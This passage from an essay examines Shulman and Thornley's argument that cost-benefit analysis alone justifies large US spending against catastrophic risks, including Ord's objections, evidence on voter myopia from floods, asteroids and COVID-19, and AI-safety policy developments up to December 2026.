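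The example supports diminishing returns, but "almost as much" is a stronger claim. By Shulman and Thornley's estimates, the $400 billion programme would leave between 1.35 and 1.75 percentage points of the decade's 1.85% risk of global catastrophe. A longtermist government could try to reduce that remaining risk, so the two policies would be nearly equal only if further spending could do little about it. Shulman and Thornley give reasons to expect steeply falling returns but don't estimate how steeply they fall.

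### Paying for refuges

Some measures would do little for people alive today but a lot for humanity's long-term prospects. The main example is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. It would save too few people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges through altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would give to uphold their moral commitments rather than to benefit themselves. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

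The idea has some precedent. The legal scholar Eric Posner (Richard Posner's son) and Sunstein argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include moral commitments. The US Department of Justice had already done something similar when it assessed a rule on access to public buildings. It noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each to help those who do.

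Economists often exclude this kind of altruism because it can distort the total. People who care about others care about the costs those others bear as well as the benefits they receive, and the two cancel out when both are counted. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for today's refuges, so no cost offsets the benefit.

The $5 is an illustration, and the authors cite no survey that asked Americans what they would pay. They do cite evidence that opinion can change. In one study, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These are large changes in moral judgement, but the respondents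 didn't have to pay anything.

If the proposal includes refuges, it does depend on concern for future generations, but only as much as voters already have. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to try to increase that concern through open argument, and to commit to never pressing governments, even privately, for more than voters' concern supports. They fear that otherwise people will suspect longtermists of planning to sacrifice the present to the future, and will shut them out of politics.

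### Ord's objections

When Shulman and Thornley posted a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord replied at length. He was sympathetic to the argument from present people's interests, but did not think it quite succeeded. He also denied that longtermism has to demand too much of people today. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still hold that there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to give up for others. People already accept such limits while believing that everyone matters equally wherever they live. Ord doesn't endorse strong longtermism himself, and he suggests in *The Precipice* that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on protecting its future, which it could afford.

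Thornley answered that the chapter was aimed only at the best-known longtermist argument. More moderate versions may avoid overshooting, but an official can't use them to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy, as they can with cost-benefit analysis.

Ord thought his 1% was close to what the chapter recommends, since $400 billion is about 2% of a year's American output. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion covers a decade. The chapter therefore recommends about 0.2% a year, a fifth of Ord's long-term target. Moderate concern for the future seems to change how much a country should spend, even if it doesn't change what it should buy first.

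Ord also objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable", because elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley accepted that arguing for future people is not undemocratic, but held that a government would still be wrong to impose costs far beyond what its citizens were willing to bear for those people. Ord agreed about extreme cases, but not about every policy that fails a cost-benefit test.

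Ord's most damaging point is that the case is much weaker for other countries. The UK has about a fifth of America's population and, by his estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same programme would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much to the British government. Even Shulman and Thornley's central benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost, and Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. For most governments, national self-interest alone would not justify a programme on this scale. They would have to find partners, fund only the cheapest parts, or give some weight to foreigners or future generations.

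### What present people stand to gain from AI

So far the argument has treated AI only as a danger, but people alive today also stand to gain from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, considers how these gains weigh against a long delay.

In their chapter, Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of Americans now alive will die of ordinary causes within ten years. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would have to cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 6.45 percentage points to benefit present Americans. For comparison, Ord puts the whole AI risk for the century at 10%. If AI would have saved only one in ten of them, a cut of about 0.65 points would be enough. A strong longtermist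 would accept the delay for a far smaller cut, because ten years is a trivial part of a long future.

Shulman and Thornley's programme would fund research that makes AI safer without slowing it down, which avoids this problem. But anyone who justifies a long pause by its benefits to present people has to count the deaths that the pause would fail to prevent. Leaving out future generations could therefore change whether a long pause is recommended, as well as the size of the budget.

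### Suspicious convergence

Wiblin and Shulman also discuss "suspicious convergence", the worry raised when very different aims happen to recommend the same action. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to protect oneself over the next thirty years were also the best way to help people living in a million years. Someone who already works on existential risk has an obvious motive to believe that the two coincide. Lifland gave this worry as his reason for doubting that the case could succeed without concern for future generations.

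In the chapter, Shulman and Thornley argue that the two standards overlap because the world spends so little on preventing the worst disasters that the cheapest measures, which look good by either standard, are still available. They put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at under $100 million a year when they wrote. They also expect the standards to diverge in some cases. A longtermist would care more about refuges and would keep spending after further spending failed the cost-benefit test. Nuclear war would matter less to a longtermist, since humanity would probably recover from it.

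This is a good answer to the charge that the two views agree too neatly. It also helps that Shulman's claim about governments is modest. A programme can be worth its cost without being the best use of the money, and many unrelated policies are worth their cost. The explanation is a weaker defence of the 0.1-point estimate, because people who favour the programme for the sake of the future may find that estimate easy to believe.

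## Why governments underspend and what Shulman would have them do

Shulman argues that governments underspend on protection against catastrophe because politicians gain little from preparing for rare disasters. He is answering an objection from 80,000 Hours that if the best protection is as cheap as he believes, it should already have attracted enough money to use up the bargains. Years earlier, he had discussed how to draw governments' attention to these risks in a conversation with GiveWell (2013).

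### What voters remember and what they can judge

Shulman gives the example of flood defence. Governments spend more on it in the years after a massive flood, then lose interest as memories fade, even though the yearly chance of a flood stays the same.

American evidence fits this pattern. The economist Carolyn Kousky explains in *An Ounce of Prevention* (Resources for the Future) that most federal money for flood prevention reaches communities only after a flood. Households behave similarly. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in a community rose by about 9% after a flood and returned to normal within about a decade. Part of the rise may be sensible, since people can learn from a flood that their risk is higher than they thought. The decline is harder to defend, because the flood is still evidence of that risk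 after people have stopped thinking about it.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared presidential election results in US counties with federal disaster spending there between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness beforehand, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent far more on relief than on preparedness in those years, so voters may not have noticed the preparedness money, but either way, funding it did not win politicians votes.

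Shulman also suspects that the average voter can't tell how large these risks are, or whether a proposed response is sensible or merely serves the people proposing it. Howard Kunreuther, who studied decisions about risk at the Wharton School, describes a similar difficulty in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Climate Change and the Future of Risk*. He thinks people's trouble grasping how likely future disasters are helped push the US flood insurance programme to the brink of insolvency.

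Voters would also learn little from results. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the chance of getting through a decade without a global catastrophe is 98.15% without their programme and 98.25% with it. A government that prepared well and one that did nothing would almost always both reach the next election without a catastrophe. Voters would have to judge the preparations themselves, and Shulman doubts they can.

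Some of their resistance is reasonable. Shulman and Wiblin discuss "defensive epistemology", roughly the habit of distrusting arguments one can't check, to avoid being talked into something foolish. When experts say they need $400 billion to prevent an unprecedented disaster, and some of it would pay for their own research, people have reason to be suspicious, but the same habit makes it hard to act on a sound warning.

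### Who pays and who benefits

Even a well-informed government might spend too little, because most of the people it would save live elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, which would lose by paying for it alone but gain if other countries contributed more than $354 billion. But each country would prefer others to pay, since it gets the protection either way.

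Individual citizens face the same problem on a smaller scale. A person who campaigns for better preparation bears the full burden of that effort but shares the benefit with 330 million others.

Competition can make matters worse with AI, because companies and countries may cut corners on safety to get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. They found that adding teams could increase the danger, as could, less obviously, letting teams know how far along their rivals were.

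Shulman and Thornley also mention the winner's curse. Suppose ten developers are equally well informed, and their estimates of the danger scatter around the truth. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, even if the average estimate is right.

### Asteroids

80,000 Hours credits the cost-benefit argument with helping NASA get money to search for asteroids headed for Earth. Shulman puts the rate of dinosaur-killing impacts at one in a million centuries, or a 1 in 100 million chance each year. Multiplying that chance by the show notes' $1,300 trillion gives the most that removing this risk would be worth to the United States, $13 million a year.

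A search is closer to a one-time expense than an annual one, because astronomers can predict the paths of most large asteroids about a century ahead. Over a hundred years, $13 million a year adds up to $1.3 billion, which is worth about $410 million today at a 3% discount rate or $185 million at 7%. These figures assume that any asteroid found in time can be deflected.

Smaller impacts strengthen the case considerably because they are much more common. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the average chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hitting Earth at 1 in 6,000 per century. If such an impact killed one American in ten, removing the risk would be worth about $220 million a year.

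A team appointed by NASA made a calculation of this kind in 2003. It estimated that systems for finding asteroids down to 140 metres across would cost between $236 million and $397 million, and concluded that the benefits greatly exceeded the costs. Two years later Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids that size or larger by 2020.

Attention had come first, though. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. Scientific American puts the force of the largest impact at six million megatons of TNT, about 240 times the world's nuclear arsenal at its peak. That month, a House committee asked NASA to catalogue the large asteroids and comets that might threaten Earth. In 1998, the year *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* came out, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the arithmetic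 rather than the spectacle.

The search for large asteroids was a clear success. By the time Ord wrote, astronomers had found about 95% of those between one and ten kilometres across, and none of those found was on course to hit Earth. He therefore put the risk from asteroids of this size over the next century at 1 in 120,000, a twentieth of the long-run average.

The search for smaller asteroids went less well. The National Academy of Sciences warned in *Defending Planet Earth: Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* that NASA could not meet the 2005 target unless Congress funded it (Phys.org, 2010). The deadline passed with more than half of those asteroids still undiscovered. Congress had accepted the aim but did not pay for it, even though asteroids are about as easy a case as a government will get. Scientists know roughly how often they strike, nobody profits from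 them, and one country can do the whole search for much less than the price of a warship.

### COVID-19

It is harder to blame voter inattention for governments' underspending on COVID-19, since voters were preoccupied with the pandemic in 2020. 80,000 Hours notes that investment in vaccine factories still fell well short of what economists recommended, in a pandemic that caused more than 15 million excess deaths and cost well over $10 trillion.

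In May 2020, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2020) set out a plan to build manufacturing capacity for 15 to 20 vaccine candidates before regulators had approved any of them. Most of the capacity would go to waste, but production could begin as soon as one candidate succeeded. By the plan's estimate, the world economy was losing $350 billion a month. At that rate, even $100 billion of factories would pay for themselves by ending the pandemic nine days sooner. Larry Summers compared building the extra capacity to ordering five pizzas if you would starve unless one arrived within two hours.

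Companies had no reason to build on that scale on their own. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) measures capacity in courses of vaccine per year, including the supply chains and staff needed to vaccinate people. In its model, capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion worldwide, or about $5,800 a course, when buyers were paying between $6 and $40. Adding capacity for another billion courses a year would have been worth $576 to $989 per additional course. A company that gets the same $40 a course whether it delivers in March or July gains almost nothing from building an extra factory, and risks losing its investment if the vaccine fails.

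Snyder (2022) reviews this research and concludes that public money has to fill the gap. He accepts that the right amount "may cause some sticker shock", but thinks the benefits far exceed it. He also recommends preparing in advance, which would reduce the cost, and exploring smaller doses, which would stretch a limited supply.

Governments followed some of this advice, but on a much smaller scale than recommended. Many signed contracts before trials had finished, and some paid directly for late-stage trials and larger factories, which is one reason vaccines arrived as fast as they did. Political self-interest doesn't obviously explain the shortfall, since a president seeking re-election in November 2020 had a strong reason to want vaccines sooner. A better explanation is Shulman's second one, that neither voters nor many of their leaders could see that a factory was worth paying for even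 if most of it went to waste. He expects the same failings to be worse for threats nobody has faced before, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

### What Shulman would have governments do

Shulman and Thornley's itemised budget shows where they would start.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plan in President Biden's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
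| Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the United States | $122.4 billion |
| Stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

More funding for the Biological Weapons Convention is the cheapest proposal and may be among the best. The convention bans biological weapons but has no power to investigate suspected breaches. Ord reported that its yearly budget was $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. He proposed $80 million, and Shulman and Thornley adopt the figure. They also want better microbial forensics, so that investigators can recognise an engineered pathogen and trace its source. That might deter a government or group that hoped to escape blame.

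Cost-benefit analysis can justify stopping projects as well as funding them. Some laboratories make pathogens more transmissible or more lethal to study them, and pathogens have escaped from research facilities before. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that costs the United States $16 trillion, as COVID-19 did, its expected cost to the country is $16 million a year, which the laboratory doesn't pay. If laboratories had to insure against such losses, many of these projects would probably look like poor value.

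For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley list mostly diplomatic measures. They would revive the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, bring the ban on nuclear tests into force and restore limits on Iran's nuclear programme. They would also have countries agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems, since a leader who loses contact with their weapons may fear that an attack has begun. None of this is expensive, but most of it needs a rival's consent, which money can't guarantee.

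The episode also covers climate change, but Shulman and Thornley leave it off their list because they think money does more good against the other three dangers. The Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, and Shulman and Thornley suggest there is a case for doing the same with catastrophes. Valuing foreign lives like American ones would multiply the benefits of their programme by about 27 and raise the cautious benefit-cost ratio from 1.6 to about 44. The climate precedent has since weakened, because in 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using the carbon estimate except where the law requires it.

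Their spending on AI would go mainly to research on making powerful systems do what people intend and on understanding how those systems work. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggested that AI could also ease the problem of judgement he had described three years earlier. He expects AI to change forecasting, science and policy advice most, so an advanced society should eventually be able to tell good preparation from bad. That will help with the risks from AI only if it happens before the most dangerous systems arrive.

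### What governments have done since 2021

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, as part of the annual defence bill. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the main threats over the next thirty years and plan how the government would protect civilians. The research organisation RAND published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024, covering asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. The act improved understanding of the risks but provided no budget for preventing them.

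Pandemic spending has closely matched Healy and Malhotra's findings. Congress approved more than $4 trillion for relief during COVID-19. The largest increase in prevention spending proposed afterwards was the biodefence plan in Biden's 2023 budget, which would have cost $88.2 billion over five years, about 2% as much. Congress did not fund it, whereas in the flood example spending on prevention at least rises for a while. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines quickly to a new virus.

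Regulation of risky research advanced further. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded work that makes pathogens more dangerous, pending a new policy. The suspension saved money and followed years of public argument over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. Shulman and Thornley credit governments with two steps they had wanted on nuclear weapons: the extension of New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, and a joint declaration by five nuclear powers that nobody can win a nuclear war. But the treaty allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

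Governments have spent little on AI safety. In 2023, Shulman and Thornley welcomed the US National Science Foundation's $20 million in AI safety grants, and Britain put an initial £100 million into its AI taskforce. Shulman and Thornley's proposal allows up to $1 billion a year.

Political attention to AI, by contrast, has grown faster than Shulman's prediction would suggest, and without a catastrophe. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters (December 2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could supply the informed judgement that voters lack, although they may not be very critical of a company that chooses and pays them.

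Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties. None of the three is law. The proposals would put much of the burden on companies, which makes them easier for a politician to support than a large new budget.

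The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Shulman discussed a similar idea in an extract in 80,000 Hours' *2024 highlightapalooza* (2024), explaining why he did not support enforced pauses in AI research. He thought a pause would do more good later, and that an early voluntary pause might use up the chance of another. There is a good case for waiting, because researchers can learn more from studying a nearly dangerous system than a weak one, and the public is more likely to accept a pause once the danger is visible. If only the careful companies pause early, they also lose the lead that would have let them slow down at the critical point.

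A well-timed pause needs a government that recognises the moment and acts quickly, and Shulman's account of floods and COVID-19 gives little reason to expect that. He could reply that governments should therefore create the legal powers early and hold them until they are needed. Even then the timing may be tight, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it.
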